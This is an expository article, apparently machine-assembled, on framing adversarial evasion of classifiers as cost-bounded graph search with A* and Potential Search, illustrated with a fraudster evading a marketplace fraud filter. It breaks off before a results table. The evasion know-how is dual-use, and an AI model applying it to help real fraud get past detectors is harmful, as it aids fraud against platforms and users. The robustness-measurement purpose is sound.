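# Bounded-Cost Search, Potential Search and A* for Generating Adversarial Examples

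## Adversarial examples as paths in a graph of possible inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately changed so that a classifier assigns it the class the attacker wants. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Most machine-learned classifiers compute a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the input is to belong to a certain class, and compare it with a decision threshold, often 0.5. Here, q(x) denotes the confidence that input x belongs to the attacker's desired class. With a threshold of 0.5, a spammer whose message has q(x) = 0.48 for "legitimate" has failed, but would succeed if changing one more word raised q(x) to 0.52.

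Changes of this kind usually have a cost, which may be money, time, or a message that sells less well. An attacker who makes them one at a time follows a path from the original input to an input on the other side of the threshold, and each step adds to the total cost. Two path-finding algorithms matter most here. A* (pronounced "A star") looks for the path with the lowest total cost. Potential Search looks for any path whose total cost is within a fixed limit, and tries to find it while searching as little as possible. Researchers call that task bounded-cost search. The two algorithms have almost all their steps in common.

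### Why attacks made for images fit poorly elsewhere

The best-known attacks on classifiers come from work on images, and they use gradients. The gradient of a classifier's error, taken at a given picture, shows for every pixel in which direction and how strongly a tiny change would raise the error. The attacker computes it, shifts all the pixels a little in the harmful direction, and repeats. To keep the picture looking the same to a person, they stay within a limit r on the distance from the original:

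maximise loss(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ r

Here the loss measures how wrong the classifier's output is, and ‖·‖ₚ is an Lp norm, which measures the size of a change. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single change.

This recipe assumes that every small change to an input gives another valid input, which is close enough to true for pictures. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) gives two cases where the assumption fails. A small perturbation of a malware file can leave a file that no longer runs, and a small perturbation of the numbers that represent a text can leave numbers that match no text anybody would write. Categorical features don't allow small steps at all. A gradient may favour moving a third of the way from "Android phone"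 to "iPhone", but an attacker has to send the payment from one or the other.

The recipe also assumes that distance is the right thing to limit. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, test that idea on an imaginary fraud detector with two features, the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. A thief starts from $200 and an Android phone. It makes little sense to ask whether a change to $201 or to an iPhone is imperceptible, and the thief has no reason to care. Someone who gets $2,000 past the detector instead of $200 has made a very visible change and profited from it. The expense of each change is what limits the thief, and an Lp distance is a poor measure of expense because it cannot handle categories properly and treats raising a feature the same as lowering it.

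### The state-space graph

A state-space graph (some papers say "transformation graph") can represent what the distance limit leaves out. Each node is a feasible input, meaning one the attacker could really produce. An edge leads from x to x′ if a single change turns x into x′, and it has a cost ω(x, x′) > 0. The cost of a path is the sum of its edge costs. The goal test q(x′) > l identifies the goal nodes, where the attack has succeeded. Here l is the decision threshold, or a higher value if the attacker wants a safety margin.

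The graph represents the attacker's practical limits by omitting inputs that cannot occur and giving irreversible changes an edge in only one direction. The classifier is used only in the goal test, so the same graph works whether the attacker knows the model's parameters (a white-box attack) or can only submit inputs and read the output (a black-box attack).

An edge in the graph may change one feature only to its next value or, as Kireev and colleagues prefer, to any other value. Continuous features need a grid. A coarse grid makes the graph smaller and the search faster, but the search will miss any lower-cost adversarial example that may lie between the grid points. Even when an algorithm is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost adversarial example, the guarantee covers only the examples in the graph.

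An invented example is small enough to solve by hand. An online marketplace uses a filter to block suspected fraudulent sellers. The filter's two features are whether the seller has passed an identity check and how many reviews the account has (0, 1 or 2). A fraudster starts with an unverified account and no reviews. Passing the check with a borrowed document costs $5. A fake review costs $4 for an unverified account but only $2 for a verified one, because people who sell reviews charge more for accounts that the marketplace may close at any time. The graph has six nodes, U0, U1, U2, V0, V1 and V2, where U means unverified, V means verified, and the digit is the number of reviews.

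| Node | q(x), confidence that the seller is honest | Changes available, with cost |
|---|---|---|
| U0 (start) | 0.10 | to U1 for $4, to V0 for $5 |
| U1 | 0.30 | to U2 for $4, to V1 for $5 |
| U2 | 0.55 | to V2 for $5 |
| V0 | 0.35 | to V1 for $2 |
| V1 | 0.65 | to V2 for $2 |
| V2 | 0.90 | none |

With a threshold of 0.5, the goals are U2, V1 and V2. Only one path leads to U2, and it costs 4 + 4 = $8. Two paths lead to V1. Review then check costs 4 + 5 = $9, and check then review costs 5 + 2 = $7. The cheapest of the three paths to V2 costs 5 + 2 + 2 = $9. So the cheapest adversarial example is V1, at $7. This is the minimal adversarial cost of the input U0. It also measures robustness, since the higher it is, the more an attacker has to spend. If a fraudster requires a confidence above 0.75, V2 is the only goal and the minimal adversarial cost rises to $9.

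The cheapest first step, a $4 review, is not on the cheapest path. An attacker who always makes the cheapest next change and never reconsiders goes from U0 to U1 to U2 and pays $8.

### The best-first loop

Listing every path works for six nodes. For real graphs the attacker needs a procedure that builds the graph as it goes and looks at as little of it as possible. Best-first search is the general form of such a procedure. It maintains two collections. OPEN holds the waiting nodes, those which the search has found but not yet worked through, and CLOSED holds the finished ones. For each node n the search also records g(n), the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n. The loop runs as follows:

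1. Take from OPEN the node with the lowest priority value.
2. If it passes the goal test, stop and return the path that led to it.
3. Otherwise put it in CLOSED and generate all its children. Generating a node's children is called expanding the node.
4. Look up each child in OPEN and CLOSED. If it is new, add it to OPEN. If it is there already and the new path is no better, throw the new path away. If the new path is better, let it replace the old one, and if the child was in CLOSED, move it back to OPEN.
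5. Go back to the first step. If OPEN is empty, no goal is reachable.

The lookup in the fourth step is duplicate detection. Apart from that, best-first algorithms differ only in their priority. A\* adds an estimate of the remaining cost to g(n), and Potential Search weighs that estimate against the remaining budget. The simplest priority is g(n) alone, which gives uniform-cost search. Stern, Felner and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-based bounded-cost search and Anytime Non-Parametric A\**, treat it as the best-first form of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. Uniform-cost search takes four rounds on the marketplace filter.

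| Round | Node taken, with g | Result | OPEN afterwards | CLOSED afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U0 (0) | finds U1 at 4 and V0 at 5 | U1 (4), V0 (5) | U0 |
| 2 | U1 (4) | finds U2 at 8 and V1 at 9 | V0 (5), U2 (8), V1 (9) | U0, U1 |
| 3 | V0 (5) | finds V1 again, now at 7 | V1 (7), U2 (8) | U0, U1, V0 |
| 4 | V1 (7) | passes the goal test | search ends | |

In round 2 the search generates two goals, U2 at $8 and V1 at $9, but it continues because it tests a node only when it removes the node from OPEN. If it tested nodes when it first generated them, it would have returned one of those two, and the attacker would have overpaid. Testing later guarantees that the search returns a cheapest path. When V1 leaves OPEN at $7, every other node in OPEN costs at least $7, and since all edges have a positive cost, no path through any of them can cost less. For the same reason, uniform-cost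 search never has to move a node from CLOSED back to OPEN, although searches that order OPEN by other priorities sometimes do.

In round 3, V1 was already waiting at $9, and duplicate detection replaced that route with the cheaper one through V0. This step can also greatly reduce the size of a search. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of a toy bot detector with two features, each of which the attacker can move up or down by one, at most thirty times. They bound the number of nodes by 4³⁰ and calculate that expanding them all, at a nanosecond each, would take 36 years. But 4³⁰ counts sequences of thirty changes, and many sequences lead to the same account. Two features with 61 possible values each give only 3,721 different nodes, which a search with duplicate detection would get through almost at once.

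The concern about node explosion is justified because the number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of features. Fifteen features with twenty values each give 20¹⁵ nodes, about 3 × 10¹⁹, and bookkeeping cannot reduce that number. Uniform-cost search expands every node that costs less to reach than the cheapest goal, however unpromising the node is.

### Three different things to look for

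So far the task has been to find the cheapest goal. An attacker may want something less demanding. Let x be the original input and c* its minimal adversarial cost. There are three problems to keep apart:

- Cheapest goal: find a goal whose path costs exactly c*.
- Goal within a factor w: given a number w > 1, find a goal whose path costs at most w · c*.
- Bounded cost: given an amount C, find any goal whose path costs at most C, with as little search as possible.

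Stern, Puzis and Felner (2011) defined the bounded-cost problem in *Potential Search*. Their 2014 article with further co-authors requires a cost strictly below C, but the difference rarely matters. On the marketplace filter, the cheapest-goal problem has one solution, V1 at $7. With w = 1.2, the limit is $8.40, so U2 at $8 is also acceptable. With C = $9, all three goals qualify.

Each problem suits a different attacker. Finding the cheapest goal suits someone who will repeat the same attack thousands of times and save money each time. It also suits a defender measuring a classifier's robustness, who needs to know the least an attack can cost. Searching within a factor w of the minimum suits an attacker or defender who will accept overpaying by a known proportion to save computing time. The bounded-cost problem suits an attacker who has only $9 to spend, or who stands to earn $9 from the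 attack and will accept any path that costs no more. This attacker has no reason to spend time distinguishing a $7 path from a $9 one. Stern and colleagues defined the bounded-cost problem without attackers in mind. Their example is a travel website whose customer needs a flight that lands before a meeting.

Bounded-cost search and search within a factor w of the minimum both accept a range of costs, but proving that a path is within the factor requires a lower bound on the minimum, which takes work that a fixed budget makes unnecessary. In round 2, the search has just generated U2 at $8. An attacker with C = $9 can stop there, because the path's total cost is below the limit. An attacker with w = 1.2 has the same path, which is in fact good enough, but can't know that yet, because V0 is still waiting at $5 and a goal might lie only a few cents beyond it. Only after round 3, when the cheapest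 waiting node costs $7, does the attacker know that c* is at least $7 and that $8 is therefore within the factor.

For the same reason, algorithms for the other two problems are poorly suited to the bounded-cost attacker. Stern and colleagues consider three obvious approaches. The first is to find the lowest-cost goal and compare its cost with C, which is correct but may take far longer than finding any goal within the bound. The second is to run an algorithm for the factor w, but the right value here is 9/7, which the attacker can work out only by already knowing that c* is 7. The third is to run an algorithm that finds a series of solutions, each with a lower cost than the last, and stop it once the cost drops below C. Such an algorithm may first spend its time on solutions that cost too much to be useful. According to Stern and colleagues, the shared fault is that none of these approaches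 uses C to choose which node to expand next.

When no goal costs C or less, a bounded-cost search can do little to avoid expanding every node within the budget. With C = $6, the attacker can discard every child that costs more than $6, and expands U0, U1 and V0, the only nodes within the budget. OPEN is then empty, which proves to the defender that nobody with $6 and these ways of changing an account can get past the filter.

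### Cost in the first work on evasion

The idea of assigning a cost to each change an attacker makes is older than the attacks on images. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Changing feature i from one value to another has a set cost, and the cost of changing a message is the sum of the costs for its features. A successful evasion brings a fixed gain. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost change that gets the message through, called the minimum cost camouflage, and makes it only if the cost is less than the gain.

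Their classifier is naive Bayes, which in effect adds up the evidence for spam from each feature and compares the total with a threshold. Each possible change to a message lowers the total by a known amount at a known cost. The adversary wants the lowest-cost set of changes that reduces the total by at least the gap, the amount by which the message exceeds the threshold. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always solves it exactly. If the evidence is rounded to whole numbers, though, the problem can be solved with a table that records the lowest-cost way to achieve a reduction of w using only the first i features. This takes time proportional to the gap times the number of feature values.

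Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The gain was 20 and each added word had a cost of 1. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at its mildest setting, the ordinary filter let through 94 unmodified spam messages. All 481 got through when the adversary could add words, and 408 did when it could only swap words for synonyms. A second classifier, built to anticipate the adversary's best move, let through 93 messages in the first case and 164 in the second. That recovery is impressive, but it depends on the generous assumptions that the defender knows the adversary's costs exactly and that the adversary still believes the filter is the ordinary one.

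Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to the assumption that the adversary knows the filter perfectly. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and a test account that can receive unlimited trial messages. They introduced the term "minimal adversarial cost" and posed an early form of the factor-w problem, in which the attacker must find a message that gets through at no more than k times the minimum cost. For linear classifiers over yes-or-no features, where every change has the same cost, they proved that k = 2 is achievable with a number of trial messages that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker starts from the message that passes, counts each difference from the ideal spam message as a change, and keeps cancelling changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still passes the result.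 When no such step remains, the cost is at most twice the minimum.

In practice the method did better than its guarantee. Against two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median cost was within 17 per cent of the minimum and the worst was 50 per cent above it. But against the naive Bayes filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run needed 261,000 trial messages and the worst about 6.5 million. In 16 to 28 per cent of runs, depending on the filter, the attacker never found a feature that made a difference to start from. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to make proofs easy rather than to save queries, and they expected that domain knowledge would greatly reduce the number needed.

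According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers largely abandoned the cost-based formulation after the discovery that image classifiers also have adversarial examples, and replaced it with limits on Lp and other mathematical distances. Such limits made sense for images because all pixels mean the same kind of thing, so one measure can cover them all, and because a picture of a cat that is changed too much is no longer a picture of a cat. But a bot account remains a bot account however much its owner changes it, as Kulynych and colleagues point out, so the changed account doesn't need to stay close to the original.

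Kireev and colleagues reintroduced costs for fraud and loan data. As in the image formulation, they counted any success within a fixed limit, but they measured that limit in money instead of distance. The 2004 formulation had sought the cheapest evasion. An attacker who expects a gain G and wants a profit of at least τ can afford any adversarial example that costs no more than G − τ. If the gain is the same for every successful example, finding one is a bounded-cost search with C = G − τ.

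## How A* and Potential Search choose the next node

A* improves on uniform-cost search by taking into account what the attacker would still have to pay. Its priority is

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here h(n) is a heuristic, a rule that estimates the cost of the cheapest path from n to a goal. The attacker normally doesn't know the true cost of that path, h*(n). The sum f(n) estimates the total cost of an attack that passes through n. The rest of the best-first loop is unchanged.

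Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced A* in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). Existing methods either guaranteed a minimum-cost path with little regard for the computing involved, or used special knowledge of a problem to save computing without guaranteeing that path. The three showed that such knowledge can guide the search without losing the guarantee, as long as the estimate of the remaining cost is never too high. In their road-map example, the straight-line distance between two cities is a safe estimate because no road between them can be shorter.

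A heuristic is admissible if h(n) ≤ h*(n) at every node. A heuristic that is 0 everywhere is admissible, and with it A* becomes uniform-cost search.

The marketplace filter has a simple admissible heuristic. Let h(n) be the price of the cheapest single change available from n, or 0 if n is already a goal. An account that is not a goal needs at least one more change, so the fraudster can't reach a goal for less than h(n). This gives h = 4 for U0 and U1, h = 2 for V0, and h = 0 for the three goals.

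| Round | Node taken, with f | Result | OPEN afterwards, with g + h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U0 (4) | finds U1 and V0 | V0 (5 + 2 = 7), U1 (4 + 4 = 8) |
| 2 | V0 (7) | finds V1 | V1 (7 + 0 = 7), U1 (8) |
| 3 | V1 (7) | passes the goal test | search ends |

Uniform-cost search took four rounds, one of which expanded U1, the account with the cheap fake review. A* never expands U1, because it estimates that every path through that node costs at least $8. However, to know where h is 0, the fraudster has to run the classifier on every node the search generates, including nodes that never leave OPEN.

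### Why the first goal to leave OPEN is the cheapest

The proof also uses g*(n), the cost of the cheapest path from the start to n. The search's recorded cost g(n) can be higher than g*(n) for a while, as it was for V1 in the earlier uniform-cost search, but never lower.

Every cheapest path from the start to a goal has cost c*, the minimal adversarial cost. For each such path, at every moment before the search ends, OPEN contains a node n′ on it with g(n′) = g*(n′). This node is the first on the path that is not in CLOSED at its lowest possible cost. If n′ is the start, the search has just begun and n′ is in OPEN at cost 0. Otherwise, the search has already expanded the node before n′ at that node's lowest possible cost, and so found n′ at cost g*(n′). Since n′ is not in CLOSED at that cost, it must be in OPEN.

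Nothing in this argument depends on the priority, so it holds for every best-first search that handles duplicates as described earlier. Admissibility comes in with the next step:

f(n′) = g*(n′) + h(n′) ≤ g*(n′) + h*(n′) = c*

The last equality holds because n′ lies on a lowest-cost path. Now suppose A* removed a goal t from OPEN with a cost g(t) above c*. The remaining cost at a goal is zero, so h(t) = 0 and f(t) = g(t) > c* ≥ f(n′). But n′ was also in OPEN, and A* always removes the node with the lowest f, so it would have removed n′ before t. The first goal that A* removes therefore has cost exactly c*.

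The search must also end. Hart and his co-authors assume that every edge costs at least some fixed δ > 0, so any node more than c*/δ steps from the start costs more than c* to reach. A* will always choose n′ over such a node. A graph with finitely many feasible inputs and positive costs satisfies the assumption about δ.

The smallest f in OPEN is at most f(n′), and f(n′) ≤ c*, so the smallest f is always a lower bound on c*, even if the search never finishes. After round 1 on the marketplace filter, the smallest f is $7, so a defender who stops there has proof that nobody can get past the filter for less than $7. Uniform-cost search needed three rounds to reach the same bound. If an attacker has found a path that costs G and the smallest f is F, that path costs at most G/F times as much as the cheapest path.

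If h is sometimes too high, the lower bound is no longer valid, but the answer may still be nearly right. *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\** (Dechter and Pearl, 1985) proves a general result about best-first search, which implies that the path A* returns costs at most the highest value of f along the cheapest path. The reasoning is the same as before, with that highest value in place of c*. If h never overestimates by more than $1, the attacker overpays by at most $1.

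### What consistency adds

Admissibility limits each estimate separately. Consistency also limits how two neighbouring estimates can differ. A heuristic is consistent if, for every edge from n to n′,

h(n) ≤ ω(n, n′) + h(n′)

With a consistent heuristic, a step can't reduce the estimate by more than the step costs, so f never falls along a path: f(n′) = g(n) + ω(n, n′) + h(n′) ≥ g(n) + h(n) = f(n). Adding up the inequality along a cheapest path shows that a consistent heuristic that is 0 at the goals is also admissible. The heuristic for the marketplace filter is consistent because the cheapest available change never costs more than the change the fraudster makes.

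If h is consistent, A* never expands a node twice. Suppose A* first removed n from OPEN at a cost above g*(n). By the argument of the proof, OPEN would also contain a node n′ on a cheapest path to n, with g(n′) = g*(n′). Applying the consistency inequality along the rest of that path gives f(n′) ≤ g*(n) + h(n) < f(n), so A* would have removed n′ first, a contradiction. Every node n therefore leaves OPEN with g(n) = g*(n), and A* never has to move a node back from CLOSED to OPEN.

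Without consistency, A* sometimes expands a node more than once. For example, with the stricter threshold of 0.75, V2 is the only goal. If h is 4 at V0 and 0 everywhere else, it is admissible, because V0 is $4 from V2, but it is not consistent, because the $2 step from V0 to V1 reduces the estimate by $4. A* expands U0, U1 and U2, and then finds V0 and V1 tied at f = 9. If it chooses V1 first, it expands it at a cost of $9. It then expands V0, finds a $7 path to V1, and has to expand V1 again. It still finds the cheapest path to V2, which costs $9.

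One repeated expansion is harmless, but on some graphs A* with an admissible but inconsistent heuristic performs on the order of 2ⁿ expansions, where n is the number of nodes within the final solution cost. *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search* (Helmert, Lattimore and colleagues, 2019) cites this result from Martelli (1977) and presents an alternative that keeps the number of expansions close to proportional to n. It limits the number of expansions and doubles the limit each time it proves too small.

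A* has to expand every node that appears in OPEN with an f below c*, since such a node might lead to a lower-cost goal. Dechter and Pearl proved that when h is consistent, any algorithm that uses the same heuristic information and guarantees a lowest-cost path must also expand every node that A* expands, apart from ties. When h is only admissible, neither A* nor any other algorithm is optimal in this sense.

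### Weighted A*

An attacker can reduce the work only by asking for less. Weighted A*, which Pohl introduced in 1970, multiplies the heuristic by a weight w > 1 and takes the node with the smallest

g(n) + w · h(n)

Remaining cost now counts for more than the cost so far, so the search favours nodes that seem close to a goal. With w = 1, the search is A*. As w grows, the order approaches that of greedy best-first search, which ranks nodes by h alone.

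If h is admissible, the path that weighted A* returns costs at most w · c*. When the search takes a goal t from OPEN, n′ is waiting there too, and t has the lower priority value or an equal one. Since h(t) = 0, that value is g(t), so

g(t) ≤ g*(n′) + w · h(n′) ≤ w · (g*(n′) + h*(n′)) = w · c*

Gilon, Felner and Stern (2016), in *Dynamic Potential Search*, give a short argument that the same limit applies throughout the search. Let F be the smallest f in OPEN, x a node that has it, and n the node that weighted A* takes. Then

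f(n) ≤ g(n) + w · h(n) ≤ g(x) + w · h(x) ≤ w · F

Every node the algorithm expands therefore has an f within a factor w of the current lower bound on c*, even though the algorithm never computes F.

Neither A* nor weighted A* suits the bounded-cost attacker. Dechter and Pearl observe that admissibility makes A* spend far too long choosing between candidates of nearly equal cost. Weighted A* needs a weight w, which the attacker can't set without knowing the optimal cost c*.

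### Ranking nodes by their chance of staying within the budget

Stern and colleagues introduced Potential Search in 2011, motivating it with a choice between two nodes under a budget of 120. Node a has g = 100 and h = 3, and node b has g = 10 and h = 90. A* expands b because its g + h is 100, compared with 103 for a. But b leaves 110 of the budget for an estimated remaining cost of 90, so the path goes over budget if the true remaining cost exceeds the estimate by more than 22 per cent. Node a leaves 20, which is more than six times its estimate.

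To make this comparison exact, they define the potential of a node as the probability that a path through it stays within the budget:

potential(n) = Pr(g(n) + h*(n) ≤ C)

The value h*(n) is fixed, but the searcher doesn't know it, so Potential Search uses a probability. In their 2014 article, Stern and colleagues define this probability precisely by imagining a node drawn at random from all those with the same heuristic value as n. The potential of n is the probability that such a node has a goal within C − g(n), the part of the cost bound left at n. If the searcher knew h* exactly, every potential would be 0 or 1.

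Calculating a potential would require the distribution of the heuristic's errors. Ranking nodes by potential requires much less. Suppose that the true cost is the estimate times a random factor, h*(n) = α · h(n), and that α has the same distribution at every node. Then

potential(n) = Pr(α · h(n) ≤ C − g(n)) = Pr(α ≤ (C − g(n)) / h(n))

The probability that α stays below a limit never falls as the limit rises, so the node with the largest (C − g)/h has the highest potential, whatever the distribution of α. The 2014 article selects the node with the largest ratio. The 2011 paper uses the inverse, h/(C − g), and selects the node with the smallest value, which gives the same order. Both papers present the result as an equivalence, which is slightly too strong. If α never exceeds 2, all nodes with a ratio above 2 have a potential of 1, but the formula still ranks them by ratio. This does no harm,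 because no node has a higher potential than the one the formula ranks first.

A different assumption about the errors gives a different order. Suppose the true cost is the estimate plus a random amount, h*(n) = h(n) + X, with the same distribution of X at every node. Then

potential(n) = Pr(X ≤ C − g(n) − h(n))

Now the node with the smallest g + h has the highest potential, so choosing nodes by potential gives the same order as A*, whatever the budget C. An attacker who believes the heuristic is off by similar dollar amounts everywhere should use this order. Only an attacker who expects larger errors on larger estimates has a reason to use the ratio.

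Stern and colleagues consider that expectation more realistic, and they too use the example of straight-line distance on a map. The farther apart two places are, the more obstacles are likely to lie between them, and the more the road will exceed the straight line. Their general method for other kinds of error is to write the true cost h* as a function of h and a random variable X, solve for X, and substitute C − g for h*. If the expression for X increases with h*, the result ranks nodes by potential. For example, h* = h^X gives log(C − g)/log h, which works when h is above 1.

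A second group, which included Jur van den Berg and Ken Goldberg, derived the same ratio from weighted A*, without using probabilities. For a given node, g + w · h ≤ C holds exactly when w ≤ (C − g)/h. The ratio is the largest weight at which the node's weighted estimate still fits within the budget, and Potential Search expands the node with the largest ratio. In effect, the search revises w at every step, using the greediest weight that keeps at least one node's estimate within the budget. The two groups published separately in 2011 and wrote the 2014 article together.

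### The same two nodes under different budgets

Suppose two nodes are waiting to be expanded. The attacker has paid $2 to reach node P and expects to pay another $5 to get from there to a goal. Node Q has cost $7 to reach and seems to be only $1 from a goal. A* expands P because its estimated total is $7, compared with $8 for Q. Potential Search expands the node with the smaller h/(C − g), where g is the cost so far, h is the estimated remaining cost and C is the budget, so its choice can change with the budget.

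| Budget C | P: 5/(C − 2) | Q: 1/(C − 7) | Potential Search expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 0.83 | 1.00 | P |
| $8.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | either |
| $10 | 0.63 | 0.33 | Q |
| $20 | 0.28 | 0.08 | Q |

The order flips at C = 8.25, where 5/(C − 2) = 1/(C − 7). With a budget of $10, the attack stays within budget if the true cost is at most 1.6 times the estimate from P, or 3 times the estimate from Q. With $8, the limit for P falls to 1.2 times the estimate, and Q allows no error. If α were equally likely to take any value between 1 and 2, the potentials of P and Q would be 60 and 100 per cent at $10, and 20 per cent and zero at $8.

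As the budget C grows, the cost already incurred matters less. C − 2 and C − 7 become almost equal, leaving only the h values, 5 and 1, to distinguish the nodes, so Potential Search approaches greedy best-first search on h. That is reasonable for an attacker with plenty of money, to whom the cost of each path so far makes little difference. A budget close to the minimum leaves little to spare, so Potential Search chooses the node with the lower estimated total cost, as A* does.

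Under the additive assumption, P ranks ahead of Q at every budget. With a budget of $10, P leaves room for an error of $3 and Q for an error of $2. With $20, the margins are $13 and $12.

### What the derivation assumes

The ratio ranks nodes by potential only if α has the same distribution at every node. Stern and colleagues also call the errors independent, which can't be literally true, because the true cost at a node depends on the true costs at its children. But comparing two nodes requires only that an estimate of $5 at one node and an estimate of $1 at another are equally likely to be too low by a given factor, even if the errors aren't independent.

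One can check the assumption by solving a sample of problems exactly and plotting true costs against estimates. The 2014 article by Stern and colleagues does this for the 15-puzzle, a four-by-four frame of numbered tiles that a player slides into order. The heuristic counts how many rows and columns each tile is from its place. For 52,523 positions from 1,000 solved puzzles, the best-fitting line was h* = 1.31h − 2.19, and the points lay close to it, so the true cost is on average nearly proportional to the estimate.

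This is decent evidence for the assumption, but it has two gaps. The derivation needs the whole distribution of h*/h to be the same for small and large estimates, and a line fitted through the averages doesn't show that the spread is the same. The positions also all came from optimal solution paths, whereas most nodes in OPEN during a search lie off those paths. Stern and colleagues claim only that the assumption holds approximately in many domains.

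Suppose this assumption fails, and the attacker's estimates are within 10 per cent of the truth around P but at least four times too low around Q. A path through P then costs at most $7.50, and one through Q at least $11. With a budget of $10, Potential Search still expands Q first, because 0.33 is less than 0.63, and it may expand many nodes behind Q before it returns to P. The attacker loses time but no money, and any path the search returns still costs at most C, because the search checks the path's actual cost, which doesn't depend on h or on any assumption about its errors.

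Even a perfect ranking by potential wouldn't always give the fastest search, because potential measures the chance that a goal within the budget exists, not how much work it would take to find. Stern and colleagues suggest that a node very near a goal might deserve preference over one that has slightly higher potential but is farther away. A related weakness is that h estimates the remaining cost, not the number of remaining changes. A node $2 from a goal through twenty ten-cent changes can take far longer to search than one $3 away through a single change. For this reason, later algorithms use a separate estimate of the number of steps.

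### When each search may stop

Like uniform-cost search, A* stops only when it removes a goal from OPEN, whereas Potential Search can stop as soon as it generates a goal with g ≤ C. On the marketplace filter with a budget of $9, Potential Search expands U0, then chooses between V0, at 2/(9 − 5) = 0.50, and U1, at 4/(9 − 4) = 0.80. It expands V0, which has the lower value, generates V1 at $7 and stops. On this small graph, stopping early saves only one removal from OPEN. On a large graph, A* may have to expand thousands of nodes after generating a goal within budget to prove that no other goal costs less.

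Potential Search also discards every node with g + h > C instead of adding it to OPEN. If h is admissible, no path to a goal through such a node can stay within C. Stern and colleagues point out that any bounded-cost search should apply this rule, and they also used it for the competing algorithms in their experiments.

Pruning never removes the last path to a goal with cost at most C. If c* ≤ C, the node n′ from the A* proof is always in OPEN with f(n′) ≤ c* ≤ C, so it isn't pruned. The search can't fail while n′ is in OPEN, and since only finitely many nodes lie within the bound, it eventually finds a goal. This argument relies on the rule that moves a node from CLOSED back to OPEN when the search finds a lower-cost path to it. Potential Search needs that rule even with a consistent h, because it doesn't expand nodes in order of f and may first reach a node by a high-cost path. Continuing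 from that path may put the goal's cost above C, even when a lower-cost path to the same node would keep it within C.

When no goal within C exists, both algorithms can prove it with about the same amount of work. A* can stop when it takes a node with f > C from OPEN. That node has the smallest f in OPEN, which is a lower bound on c*, so c* exceeds C. Potential Search stops when OPEN is empty. By the time it stops, each algorithm has expanded every node it found with f ≤ C. With a consistent h, they expand the same nodes in a different order, except that Potential Search may expand some of them more than once.

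A good heuristic shortens the proof. Without one, the search had to expand U0, U1 and V0 to prove that the fraudster could not succeed within a budget of $6. With the cheapest-next-change heuristic, it expands only U0, finds U1 at f = 8 and V0 at f = 7, and discards both, which leaves OPEN empty. The discarded nodes also give a lower bound on the minimal adversarial cost. A cheapest path must leave the searched region through one of them, so it costs at least $7, the smaller of their f values. IDA*, a relative of A* that saves memory by running a series of depth-first searches, uses the same fact. Helmert and colleagues describe how the smallest cost pruned in one search becomes the limit for the next.

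### Multiplying the heuristic by a constant

If an attacker multiplies every estimate h by the same number k > 0, each priority h/(C − g) also gets multiplied by k, so Potential Search's order stays the same. The derivation agrees, because replacing h with k · h replaces α with α/k, which still has one distribution for all nodes. Potential Search can therefore use a heuristic that isn't in dollars, as long as it is proportional to dollars. This matters when attackers build heuristics from a classifier's confidence, which isn't measured in money.

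Scaling the heuristic can change which node A* chooses. If the heuristic is multiplied by k, the priorities of P and Q become 2 + 5k and 7 + k, which are equal at k = 1.25. Doubling the heuristic gives 12 and 9, so A* switches from P to Q. Weighted A* rescales the heuristic this way deliberately. Adding a constant to the estimate of every node that isn't a goal can instead change Potential Search's choice, while A* ranks those nodes as before. If the constant is $2, A* still prefers P, at 9 to Q's 10. With a budget of $10, Potential Search's ratios become 7/8 = 0.88 for P and 3/3 = 1.00 for Q, so it switches from Q to P.

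In both algorithms, the pruning test g + h > C depends on the scale of h. Suppose the estimates for P and Q are exactly right, the budget is $8, and the attacker then doubles h. P still comes before Q, but g + h is now $12 for P and $9 for Q, so both are discarded. The search ends with the false conclusion that no attack fits the budget, although P led to one for $7, and a defender could mistake this result for proof of robustness.

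Stern and colleagues therefore prune by g alone when h is not admissible, discarding a node only when its path cost has already reached the budget. This is safe, but it loses most of the benefit of pruning, and proving that no goal exists again requires expanding every node reachable within the budget. The attacker can do better if they know that h never overestimates by more than a factor of k, because h/k is then admissible. Potential Search can use h/k for both pruning and ranking, since dividing by k doesn't change the order in which it ranks nodes. A* can also use h/k to regain its guarantee of finding the cheapest path, but the smaller estimates make its order closer to that of uniform-cost search, so it usually has to expand more nodes.

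## What Potential Search achieved on puzzles and planning problems

In 2011 Stern and colleagues tested Potential Search on the 15-puzzle and on a problem about communication networks. Every move in the puzzle costs 1, so a solution's cost is its number of moves. The heuristic was the Manhattan distance, the count of rows and columns described above. It is admissible and takes almost no time to compute.

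The two main algorithms compared with Potential Search were variants of weighted A*. Anytime Weighted A* runs weighted A* with a fixed w and keeps searching for lower-cost solutions after finding the first. Optimistic Search also takes the node with the lowest g + w · h, but it switches to g + h when no waiting node seems likely to improve on the best solution so far. Stern and colleagues ran both algorithms with w = 1.5, 2 and 3 and stopped each run at the first solution within the cost bound C.

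In one trial, all 75 random starting positions had the same budget. With 90 moves allowed, Potential Search expanded on average 1 per cent as many nodes as A* needs to find a shortest solution. This rose to 4 per cent with 65 moves and 23 per cent with 55. Optimistic Search with w = 1.5 did better at 55 and 60 moves, expanding 13 and 11 per cent as many nodes as A*. From 65 moves upwards, no other algorithm beat Potential Search, although a few tied with it after rounding.

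In another trial, the budget was a multiple of each puzzle's optimal cost c*. The table gives the average number of nodes expanded at six of the ten budgets.

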